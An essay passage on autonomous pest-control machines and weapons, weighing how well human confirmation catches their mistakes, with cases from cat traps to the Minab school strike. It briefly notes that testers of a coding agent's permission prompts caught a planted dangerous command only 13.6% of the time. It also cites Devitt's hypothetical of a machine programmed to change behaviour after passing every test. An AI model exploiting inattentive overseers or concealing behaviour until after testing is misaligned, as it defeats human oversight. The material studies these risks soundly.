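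The effect on the forest's cats was modest. Changes in detections ranged from a 49% fall to a 4% rise, and only one of the four trials showed a significant drop compared with a site without traps. Other cats seem to have moved in quickly. Page, in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, calls the same trial a "solid success" with reductions of up to 49%. Page is chief executive of South West NRM, which ran the trial jointly with DBCA.

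### Traps with a camera that recognises cats

When land managers started using the trap outside the desert, it began firing on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, according to *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025), an essay based on fieldwork with rangers and ecologists. In response, the makers added the AI camera to newer units.

The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped develop the camera, says developers train the software on pictures of the species found in each area. It describes the resulting rate of non-target detections as "almost zero" and calls the improvement statistically significant, but gives no counts with the claim.

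Pedler and colleagues report that their camera units fired at 43.9% of 123 cats and at no non-targets. The rate for cats is hardly better than that of the laser units in standard mode. The absence of mistakes is encouraging, but the camera units were available for only 601 nights. The laser units made 11 mistakes in 4,723 nights. At that rate, 601 nights would bring 1.4 mistakes on average, with about a one in four chance of none. Every machine of this kind raises the statistical question of how much testing is needed before zero mistakes is good evidence of a low error rate.

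A larger trial of camera units ran in the jarrah forest for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026. Page reports that cat activity fell and that DBCA is still analysing the data, but gives no error rates.

### Why results from one place do not carry over

| Trial | Cat passes selected | Highest error rate for a non-target with at least 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, five South Australian sites | 82% of 66 | Poultry, 18% of 62 |
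| Moseby and colleagues, fenced desert paddock | 77% of 43 | No errors |
| Rickards and colleagues, mainly Tasmania | 48% | Tasmanian devil, 23% of 528 |
| Pedler and colleagues, Strzelecki Desert | 26% of 1,144 | Red kangaroo, 0.7% of 1,191 |
| Wayne and colleagues, jarrah forest, standard mode with poison | 42% of 12 | Western grey kangaroo, 3.8% of 52 |

Part of the spread comes from changes to the trap. Pedler and colleagues think the manufacturer had made the software more cautious since the earlier trials, which would explain why it selected fewer cats. They installed 11 software upgrades during their trial. The 82% figure describes a device that has since changed a great deal.

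The animals at a site matter more for safety. An overall error rate is an average over the animals that walked past, so one species that often triggers the trap by mistake can dominate it. At the Tasmanian rate, devils alone would push a trap over the 0.5% limit if they made up only about 2% of the non-targets at a site. The same trap could pass easily on an island without devils. The quolls showed that experts cannot reliably predict which species will cause these errors.

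The same species can face a different risk in another state, so a wallaby that would survive being wrongly sprayed in Western Australia might die elsewhere. Read and colleagues estimate that less than a third of a 12 mg cartridge would kill a tammar wallaby, while Wayne and colleagues estimate that it would take about eight cartridges of 8 mg. For brush-tailed possums, the first estimate is again less than a third of a cartridge, and the second, for possums in Western Australia's jarrah forest, is 44 cartridges. The estimates probably differ because 1080 occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and animals that evolved alongside those plants tolerate it.

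Most of the trials also took place on conservation land with few people or pets nearby. The Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) described its trial on farmland and bush around Dryandra, in Western Australia, as one of only two on private property. Small dogs are more likely to be found on a farm than in a national park. They are easy to mistake for cats and very sensitive to 1080.

The ground also differs. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest scrape a clearing level with a shovel before setting up a trap. The ranger had also built an aluminium stand for the soft ground, fitted a bigger solar panel because of the shade, and put artificial grass under the trap to keep rain from splashing mud onto the sensors.

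Users generally repeat the photo-only test at each new site, often for several months, until the trap stops picking out the wrong animals. A national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." The test can also show that a trap is in the wrong place. Before loading the poison at Central Perup, Wayne and colleagues moved one trap away from a spot busy with woylies.

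## What a human check catches and what it misses

A person who must approve each of a machine's attacks works as a second classifier. They see only what the machine has selected and sort it again into targets and non-targets.

### Two classifiers in a row

Suppose that a machine wrongly selects 1 in 100 of the non-targets it encounters, and that a person rejects 90% of those mistakes. The machine then harms 1 non-target in 1,000. If the likeness that fooled the machine also fools the person, who rejects only 30% of the mistakes, it harms 7 in 1,000. In general:

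share of non-targets harmed = f × (1 − r)

Here f is the machine's false-positive rate and r is the share of its mistakes that the person rejects.

It is tempting to take r from a test of how well the person recognises animals in general. That works only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's, meaning that the person is no more likely to be wrong about an animal that fooled the machine than about any other. Imagine an expert and a novice who each look at the same 10,000 non-targets, 100 of which the machine has wrongly selected:

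| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targets recognised correctly | 9,900 (99%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Where the errors fall | Mostly on animals that also fool the machine | Evenly across all animals |
| Machine's mistakes let through | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Non-targets harmed | 7 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The expert makes a tenth as many errors as the novice but lets seven times as many animals come to harm. A second expert who misjudges the same 70 animals would save none of them. A second novice whose errors were independent of the first's would cut the harm to 1 animal in 10,000.

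How independent a human check is from the machine depends largely on what each looks at. The early cat traps used only laser measurements. When a rock blocked a beam and a trap misclassified tammar wallabies as cats, anyone with the photograph could see they were wallabies. The newer units classify partly from a camera picture, and a person asked to approve the shot would probably see the same picture, so a blur or an odd angle could lead both to misidentify the animal.

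The person will also reject some real targets. The invented trap in the first section selected 90 of 100 cats and 50 other animals. If a person approves 90% of those cats and rejects 90% of the other animals, the trap sprays 81 cats and five other animals. Precision rises from 64% to 94%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%. If the person rejects only 30% of the other animals, recall still falls to 81%, but precision rises only to 70%.

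### Deferring to the machine

In practice r can drop sharply once the person knows the machine's verdict. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems when the system gives no alert. In a confirmation step the main danger is acting on wrong advice, because every picture comes with the machine's verdict.

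*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all the radiologists rated roughly 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

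These radiologists could read mammograms, but a wrong suggestion led most of them to make the same error as the supposed machine. Experience helped, though even the best group went wrong more than half the time. The figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, because the suggestions were simulated and were wrong 12 times in 40, which would be poor for a real product.

Wrong advice did much less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall. The damage may have been smaller partly because these participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee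 teachers, supports that explanation. Most confirmation steps instead show the machine's proposal first.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a targeting decision. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

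In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but cannot prove it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. However, this figure includes every trial in which a participant did not switch answers, which seems to include those where the first answer was already right. The true rate is probably much lower.

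Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. But experts can also show the bias, as with the mammograms. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

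These results vary too much for anyone to take r from the literature, so the people who run a confirmation step have to measure it with their own reviewers and pictures.

### When mistakes are rare

As a machine improves, fewer of the pictures it sends for approval are mistakes, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Someone approving each firing of the poison-loaded traps in the Strzelecki Desert would have received about one picture every three nights and should have refused about one in 28 of them.

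People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When targets appear in 10% of pictures or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In real cancer screening and baggage checks, targets are present in well below 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

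A reviewer who rarely sees a mistake can miss more of them, which can undo much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose that engineers cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and that the reviewer then rejects 60% of the false positives instead of 90%. The share of non-targets harmed falls from 10 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, so a tenfold improvement in the machine makes the machine and reviewer together only two and a half times better.

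The 40% figure may be too pessimistic for a confirmation step, because participants in these experiments usually search for a small item in a cluttered display, whereas a reviewer judges one animal that the machine has already found. Results from software are closer to the task but no more reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automatic replacement for the coding agent's permission prompts, reports that users approve 97% of those prompts. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, falling to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

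Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets, in which participants learned whether they had been right, increased detection. The bursts also made participants report more targets that were not there. For a reviewer looking for the machine's mistakes, that would mean refusing more targets the machine had identified correctly.

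Inattention seems to be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and linked most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. A second reviewer would help less than the formula predicts if both reviewers find the work equally dull.

Planted tests look more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered trials with known targets among the ordinary ones and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. Participants then missed fewer rare targets. But when there were two kinds of rare target, the letters T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that participants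 looked more readily at shapes like the ones planted most often, but did not inspect more items. If this holds for wildlife, testing a reviewer with pictures of wallabies will not do much to help them spot pugs.

### Time

Experiments do not show that hurried people always defer more to the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings as ambiguous and suggests the effect of time pressure depends on the task. Extra time does not reliably improve the answer either, since forcing people to slow down was one of the remedies that failed when targets were rare.

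Some machines, such as the cat trap, leave no time for any check. When a reviewer has seconds or minutes, the value of the check depends on whether new information can arrive in that time, such as a view from another angle, a reply to a question, or a change in what the target is doing. A reviewer who looks at the same symbol for a minute may learn nothing more from it.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

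The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews appear to have intercepted nine ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot mistakenly tracked a third friendly aircraft, which bombed a radar in response.

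The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry, is the fullest official account of any of these incidents. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

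The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Their two pieces of evidence, the computer's hostile-missile symbol and the missing IFF reply, were not independent, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

The computer's other criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

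Other information might have saved the aircraft. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

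Waiting would also have helped the crew, because the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at identifying false alarms.

On 2 April, two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but according to SpaceNews, the board concluded in the published summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

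The crew made the decision to fire, but Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, which leaves them little basis for a different conclusion, as MIT Technology Review explains. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* calls the main human failing a loss of effective control, and defines effective control as operators, rather than the automated system, making the final decision to engage.

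Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's internal investigation. Other counts, which include adults, range from more than 150 to more than 170.

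American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite pictures, surveillance and other intelligence. Senior US officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and the main US target database had wrongly listed the building as a military site for years. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

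Each of those reviews was a human check, but repeating them did little good if the reviewers relied on the same outdated entry. Satellite pictures, which were independent evidence, showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. A simple program that consults a different source could be a better second check than another officer with the same file.

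Nothing published shows that AI chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its sources in March. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

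Those officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. These statements can both be true if staff relied on Maven to check for old intelligence and Maven was not meant to do so, in which case nobody checked. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

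Haste probably made matters worse. The officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to settle the targets, and they also pointed to cuts in staff who work to protect civilians. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. But many people worked in parallel, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so we can't tell from the pace how long anyone spent on the school.

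Software like Maven can also leave fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

US doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

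### What makes a confirmation step worth keeping

A confirmation step needs to give the reviewer enough time to learn something, and the machine should not act if nobody answers in that time. The starfish robot was slow enough to work this way. The cat trap could work this way only if it caged the animal first.

The reviewer also needs information that the machine did not use. For a trap, that could be an image from a second camera at a different height. For a military target, it could be a recent picture or a list of schools from outside the targeting database. Designers can keep the machine's classification from influencing the reviewer by showing only the raw picture until the reviewer has answered, which adds a little time but requires no new equipment.

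Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, and refusing must be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected its errors less often when a correction took extra effort. An operator who can approve with one tap but must justify a refusal to a commander faces much stronger pressure of the same kind. Rules that require human judgment over the use of force do little if doctrine and training push operators to approve.

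The number of refusals does not show whether human confirmation works. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be checking an excellent machine or may have stopped looking, and the records will look the same. The refusals that QUT's researchers made over COTSbot's tether would have measured only the robot's errors that they noticed. Planting mistakes among the requests can distinguish a good machine from an inattentive reviewer, provided that the planted mistakes cover every kind the machine makes and that approving one never triggers a real shot. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted mistakes, they still prevent some harm, but nobody should set the machine's permitted error rate as though they caught 90%.

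## The arguments for removing confirmation and the replies to them

Designers, land managers and military planners make seven main arguments for letting a machine act without human approval. Each has one premise about the task and one about confirmation.

| Argument | Premise about the task | Premise about confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | There are more targets than the available people can deal with. | Approving each act takes too many people. |
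| Speed | The target is gone, or has done its damage, within seconds. | Nobody can answer in time. |
| Lost communications | The machine must work under water, in remote places or despite jamming. | A request for approval will not get through. |
| Danger to workers | People who do the job by hand risk injury or death. | Keeping a person involved keeps a person at risk. |
| Human error | People get tired, bored and frightened. | The machine makes fewer mistakes by itself. |
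| Less harm | The existing method, such as poison bait, kills more non-targets. | Only an unattended machine is cheap enough to replace it. |
| Good record | The machine has made few mistakes while people approved its acts. | It will do as well without them. |

The premises about the task are mostly true, but the premises about confirmation are weaker, because a machine can often do the task while a person still approves each act.

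### Scale, speed and lost communications

The Great Barrier Reef has too few divers to control its crown-of-thorns starfish. Physics Today's *Robot designed to eradicate coral-killing starfish* (2015) gave this shortage as the reason for COTSbot, and the COTS Control Innovation Program still reports that more reefs need control than its tools and money allow. Control crews protect several hundred of the more than 3,000 reefs each year.

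But a robot that waits for approval can also replace a diver. Divers kill about three starfish an hour, mainly because finding them takes so long. Suppose a robot killed them at the same rate and a person needed ten seconds to approve each injection. Approvals would take 30 seconds of every hour, so removing them would speed up the robot by less than 1%. A hundred such robots would need 300 approvals an hour, or 50 minutes of one person's time. That person's attention would soon drift, so a few people would have to take turns, but that is still far fewer than 100 divers.

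The scale argument is much stronger for lasers that kill salmon lice. In a trial described below, each laser fired roughly 10,000 pulses a day. If the 2,500 units in use at the end of 2025 fire as often, approving one day's pulses at one second each would take a person nearly 7,000 hours.

The philosopher Devitt (2021) points out in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that one fault in an autonomous weapon could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies, whereas a soldier's mistake affects one unit. Devitt therefore expects people to demand far more competence from the machine than from a soldier in the same conditions.

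The argument from speed is also strongest for lasers. According to the Research Council of Norway's *Norwegian company uses laser to kill salmon lice*, a salmon swims past the laser unit in one to two seconds, and the unit must find the louse, aim and fire in that time.

Other machines have to act quickly because of how they are designed. The cat trap has a quarter of a second to act because it sprays cats as they walk past. A cage could hold the same cat until morning, when a ranger could look for a collar. The main objection to cages is the cost of having somebody visit each one, though the captured animals would also suffer some stress.

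An incoming missile can leave a ship's crew no time to approve each shot. Devitt defends the automatic Phalanx gun because its criteria are narrow. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed lies within set limits, and Devitt thinks only a weapon could pass. But the Patriot system also had criteria for recognising a missile, and a British Tornado aircraft coming in to land met them. The need for speed does not make the machine accurate. The crew can at least choose when to switch the gun to automatic, and keep it off when friendly aircraft are near.

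Lost communications are a problem under water, where radio signals hardly travel, and in war, where an enemy can jam a link or trace it to its source. But a machine that loses its link can stop. Devitt describes a drone that normally relies on its own cameras, a human operator and separate intelligence to identify a target. If the enemy cuts its communications, it has only the cameras. Devitt thinks that may be too little evidence to act on, so the drone may have to withdraw.

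How much is lost by waiting for confirmation depends on the target. A starfish will probably still be on the same reef the next day. A robot could photograph starfish on one dive, surface to send the pictures, and go back for those a person had approved, although it would have to find each one again. An enemy tank may leave or fire before a person answers. But an enemy who can jam the link to that person may also be feeding the machine false data, so the link can fail just when a human check is most valuable.

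### Danger, human error and the comparison with bait

A person can approve what a machine does without being near it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a contest for robots that could work in disaster areas too dangerous for people. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, notes that human teams controlled the robots' actions. The danger to workers was a good reason to build the robots, but danger is a reason to let a machine act alone only when the link to its operator puts people at risk. This could happen if a crew has to sit in rough seas to hold a robot's tether, or if a radio signal gives away a soldier's position.

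The argument from human error is best known from the debate over weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would not act out of fear or anger. People who check machines do make many mistakes, but in a pure confirmation step they can only approve or refuse what the machine proposes. Even a reviewer who approves everything therefore adds no victims to those the machine would have hit without review. The reviewer's mistakes can lead to missed targets, and review adds delay and wages.

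There are three exceptions. Some operators can also attack when the machine advises against it, as the crew of the Vincennes did. In missile defence, a missile that isn't stopped may kill the people on the ship. A weak check can also do harm by making others careless, for instance if engineers release a worse machine because they expect the operator to catch its errors. In that case, it may be safer to abolish the check and hold the machine to a higher standard than to keep a nominal check.

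The comparison with bait is harder to answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for every 100 cats killed, bait also kills 40 other animals, an unattended trap kills five and a trap with human confirmation kills one. Supporters are right that the unattended trap saves 35 animals compared with bait, but it also kills four more than the trap with confirmation, as critics point out. The critics' comparison is fairer if land managers could afford to supervise the traps.

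If they could not, the answer may change. Suppose supervision costs so much that managers can trap only half as many cats and must use bait for the rest. For every 100 cats, the supervised traps and the bait together would kill about 20 other animals, four times as many as the unattended traps. Anyone who uses this argument therefore needs to show what land managers would do without the unattended machine, and what supervision would cost. In the Strzelecki Desert, a professional shooter was an alternative to bait and cost about as much per cat as the traps.

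### A good record under supervision

COTSbot's developers relied on its good record under supervision when they stopped approving each injection, according to Cosmos.

A robot's record under supervision can look good because of the supervisor. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 injections and a person refuses 40 because the animal is not a starfish. If the other 960 animals are all starfish, the robot's record will be perfect, but without the person it would have made 40 mistakes. The remedy is to count the refusals too, and to have somebody else check a sample of the approved injections for mistakes the person missed.

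The conditions may also change. In the 2018 chapter, Devitt argues that trust earned in one setting does not automatically carry over to another. A system that works well for native English speakers may fail where people mix languages, and one trained with one platoon may need retraining for the next. Pest-control machines face similar changes. Engineers upgrade the software, rangers move the trap, and the operator who used to steer a robot away from difficult places is no longer there.

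Devitt also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it looks green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Before that date, every green emerald anyone examines fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", so the observations alone cannot show which is true. Devitt imagines malicious programmers setting a machine to change its behaviour in 2025, long after it has passed every test.

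Sabotage is an extreme case, and no amount of testing rules it out completely. But even without sabotage, a good record is useful only if there is some reason to think that the causes of the machine's behaviour will stay the same. For a cat trap, the reason could be that it will run the same software on level ground among the same species. A record of hundreds of approved acts is good evidence about the next hundred in those conditions, but much weaker evidence about how the trap will act in a new forest.

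### Whether the salmon-lice lasers work

A machine that fails at its job has no benefit to weigh against the risks of running it unattended. The lasers in Norwegian salmon farms are a useful test because they already operate on a commercial scale without human confirmation. The Institute of Marine Research trial mentioned earlier found no benefit from them, and it also shows how hard it can be to find out why such a machine fails.

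*Salmon lice survive the straight shooter*, by Bui, Geitung and colleagues, describes a 54-day trial on a farm in western Norway, in six cages that each held about 160,000 salmon. The researchers put two lasers in every second cage. Stingray controlled the lasers from its office in Oslo and kept them running for about 20 hours a day. At the end, the fish carried an average of 1.26 mobile lice each in the cages with lasers and 1.25 in those without.

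The lasers had fired often enough to make a difference. After the first week, the two cages that kept both lasers throughout averaged about 17,500 and 21,700 pulses a day. Across all three cages, the lasers fired between 0.04 and 0.38 pulses per louse per day, depending on the cage and the date, so they would have cleared between 4% and 38% of the lice each day if every pulse had removed one. Bui and colleagues conclude that most pulses did not remove a louse.

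Either the lasers often fired at things that were not lice, or they hit lice without killing them. Bui and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no data on what the lasers had aimed at. They occasionally found live lice with damage that a pulse might have caused, which suggests that at least some survived a hit. The units already send pictures of lice to a database used to train the software. Nobody could approve 20,000 pulses a day, but someone outside the company could easily have reviewed the pictures behind a random sample of 200 and estimated how many pulses were aimed at lice.

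The trial found no sign that the lasers hurt the salmon. Eye injuries were a particular concern because the software could mistake an eye for a louse. Seven of 607 fish had severe eye damage, five of them from cages with lasers, but those numbers are too small to show a difference. About 1% of the fish in each group died.

The trial had only three cages in each group, and the cages differed enough from each other at the end that it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Bui and colleagues calculated that they had enough data to detect an effect, but they counted repeated samples from the same cage as separate replicates. A reduction large enough to replace other treatments would have been harder to miss.

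Fletcher reports in *Stingray defends louse laser's track record* that the company's general manager called the results "misleading". The cages were unusual because they kept the salmon below the water where most lice are, except in a "snorkel", a tube that let the fish reach the surface, so the results may not apply to ordinary cages. But the snorkel confines the fish to a smaller volume, which Bui and colleagues think could have brought more of them within the lasers' range of about 1.5 metres.

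Later results are more favourable. Worm and colleagues found that farms with lasers were half as likely to need treatment in a given week, with similar differences for every type of treatment. Those farms had no more lice than others, even though they relied less on cleaner fish, which eat lice. Worm is Stingray's head of research, according to Fish Farming Expert's *Significantly fewer treatments needed at farms with lice lasers*. The salmon farmer Nordlaks went a year without delousing at its largest site, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Nordlaks invests in 50 Stingray lice lasers after "sensational" trial results*, and is now installing lasers at 20–30% of its sites. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single site with no comparison cages, but Nordlaks presumably believes the lasers work, since it is buying 50 of them.

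These findings can all be true. Stingray may have improved the lasers since the winter of 2018–19, they may work better in ordinary cages, and the farms that buy them may be better run. Another controlled trial, with current lasers in ordinary cages and an independent check of what they fire at, would settle most of the dispute.

### Who answers for a mistake

If nobody approved an act, it may be unclear who is to blame for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers trying the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission or the robot, and sees serious difficulties with each. This is the problem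 of the responsibility gap, and The Gradient sets out the argument as follows:

1. In some settings, including war, it is unjust not to punish those who commit grave wrongs.
2. If autonomous robots operate in those settings, nobody will deserve punishment for the harm they cause.
3. It is therefore unjust to use autonomous robots in those settings.

One reply, which the philosopher John Danaher discusses, is strict liability, under which a commander is responsible for any wrongful harm the robot does, whether or not the commander was at fault. This would give commanders a strong reason to be careful. But the argument is about who deserves punishment, and a commander who took every reasonable precaution may not deserve any. Danaher also worries that people who want to see someone punished may make scapegoats of programmers or manufacturers.

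The Gradient's own answer is that future robots could deserve blame themselves. They would need what the article calls "machine guilt", an internal state that records how wrong an action was and changes how the robot judges such actions in future. This state would respond to human criticism, but the robot would not have to feel anything.

As evidence that people would accept this, the article cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants that they had lost. Afterwards, 65% of them held Robovie at least partly accountable, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming a robot that had decided nothing. This supports Danaher's worry about scapegoats at least as well as it supports punishing robots.

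The claim that nobody will deserve punishment is too strong for existing machines. Somebody chooses a cat trap's site, its setting and the error rate they will accept, even though they don't choose which wallaby it sprays by mistake. If they skipped the test without poison, or ignored its results, they are to blame for the deaths that follow, much as a driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for a crash. The claim does hold when a machine does something that no careful designer or user could have foreseen. That is more likely with a machine that keeps learning after its release than with one that relies on four laser beams and fixed rules.

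A confirmation step does not always ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot, but they were following their rules with poor information and had about a minute to decide. An approver in that position can be blamed for a mistake that was almost impossible to catch.

### Whether reliability is enough

Devitt uses theories of knowledge to ask what else would justify a lethal act if the machine is very reliable and somebody will be held responsible for it. One theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain how the process works. We trust thermometers on this basis. The theory suits neural networks, because engineers can measure how often a network is right without being able to follow its reasoning.

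A reliable source can still be right by luck. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a military building. A usually accurate data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be walking past. The soldier's belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, yet she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. For this reason, on a theory Devitt takes from Robert Nozick, she does not know that civilians are there.

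A cat trap can have the same fault. If a rock blocks its lowest beam, the trap may correctly spray the next cat, but it might also have sprayed a wallaby if one had come instead. The fault would not show up in the trap's tally of hits until a wallaby came past.

Devitt then draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is like an archer hitting the target through skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding where a belief came from and how it fits with everything else one knows. Devitt proposes that an autonomous drone could navigate and sort its camera pictures using probabilities, and carry on when it was unsure. But it would need reflective knowledge, together with appropriate human input and control, before using lethal force.

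On Devitt's account, reliability alone is not enough to justify killing a person, but it is less clear what would be. Devitt suggests that layered statistical models might one day give a machine reflective knowledge, but offers no test for whether a machine has it. Devitt also asks what level of competence would justify releasing such a weapon, but gives no figure.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any act belongs to many groups of acts, and the machine may be reliable in one group and unreliable in another. When a kangaroo walks past a cat trap, the relevant figure is the trap's error rate for kangaroos, not its much lower overall rate. It is usually sensible to judge the machine by the narrowest group for which there is enough data, but collecting that data takes much longer than measuring an overall average.

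The reliability a machine needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the 2018 chapter, Devitt gives the example of a robot that drops one in ten of the peppers it picks. That may be acceptable on a farm, but the same software would not be acceptable for lifting children out of a boat.

### Robots in place of predators

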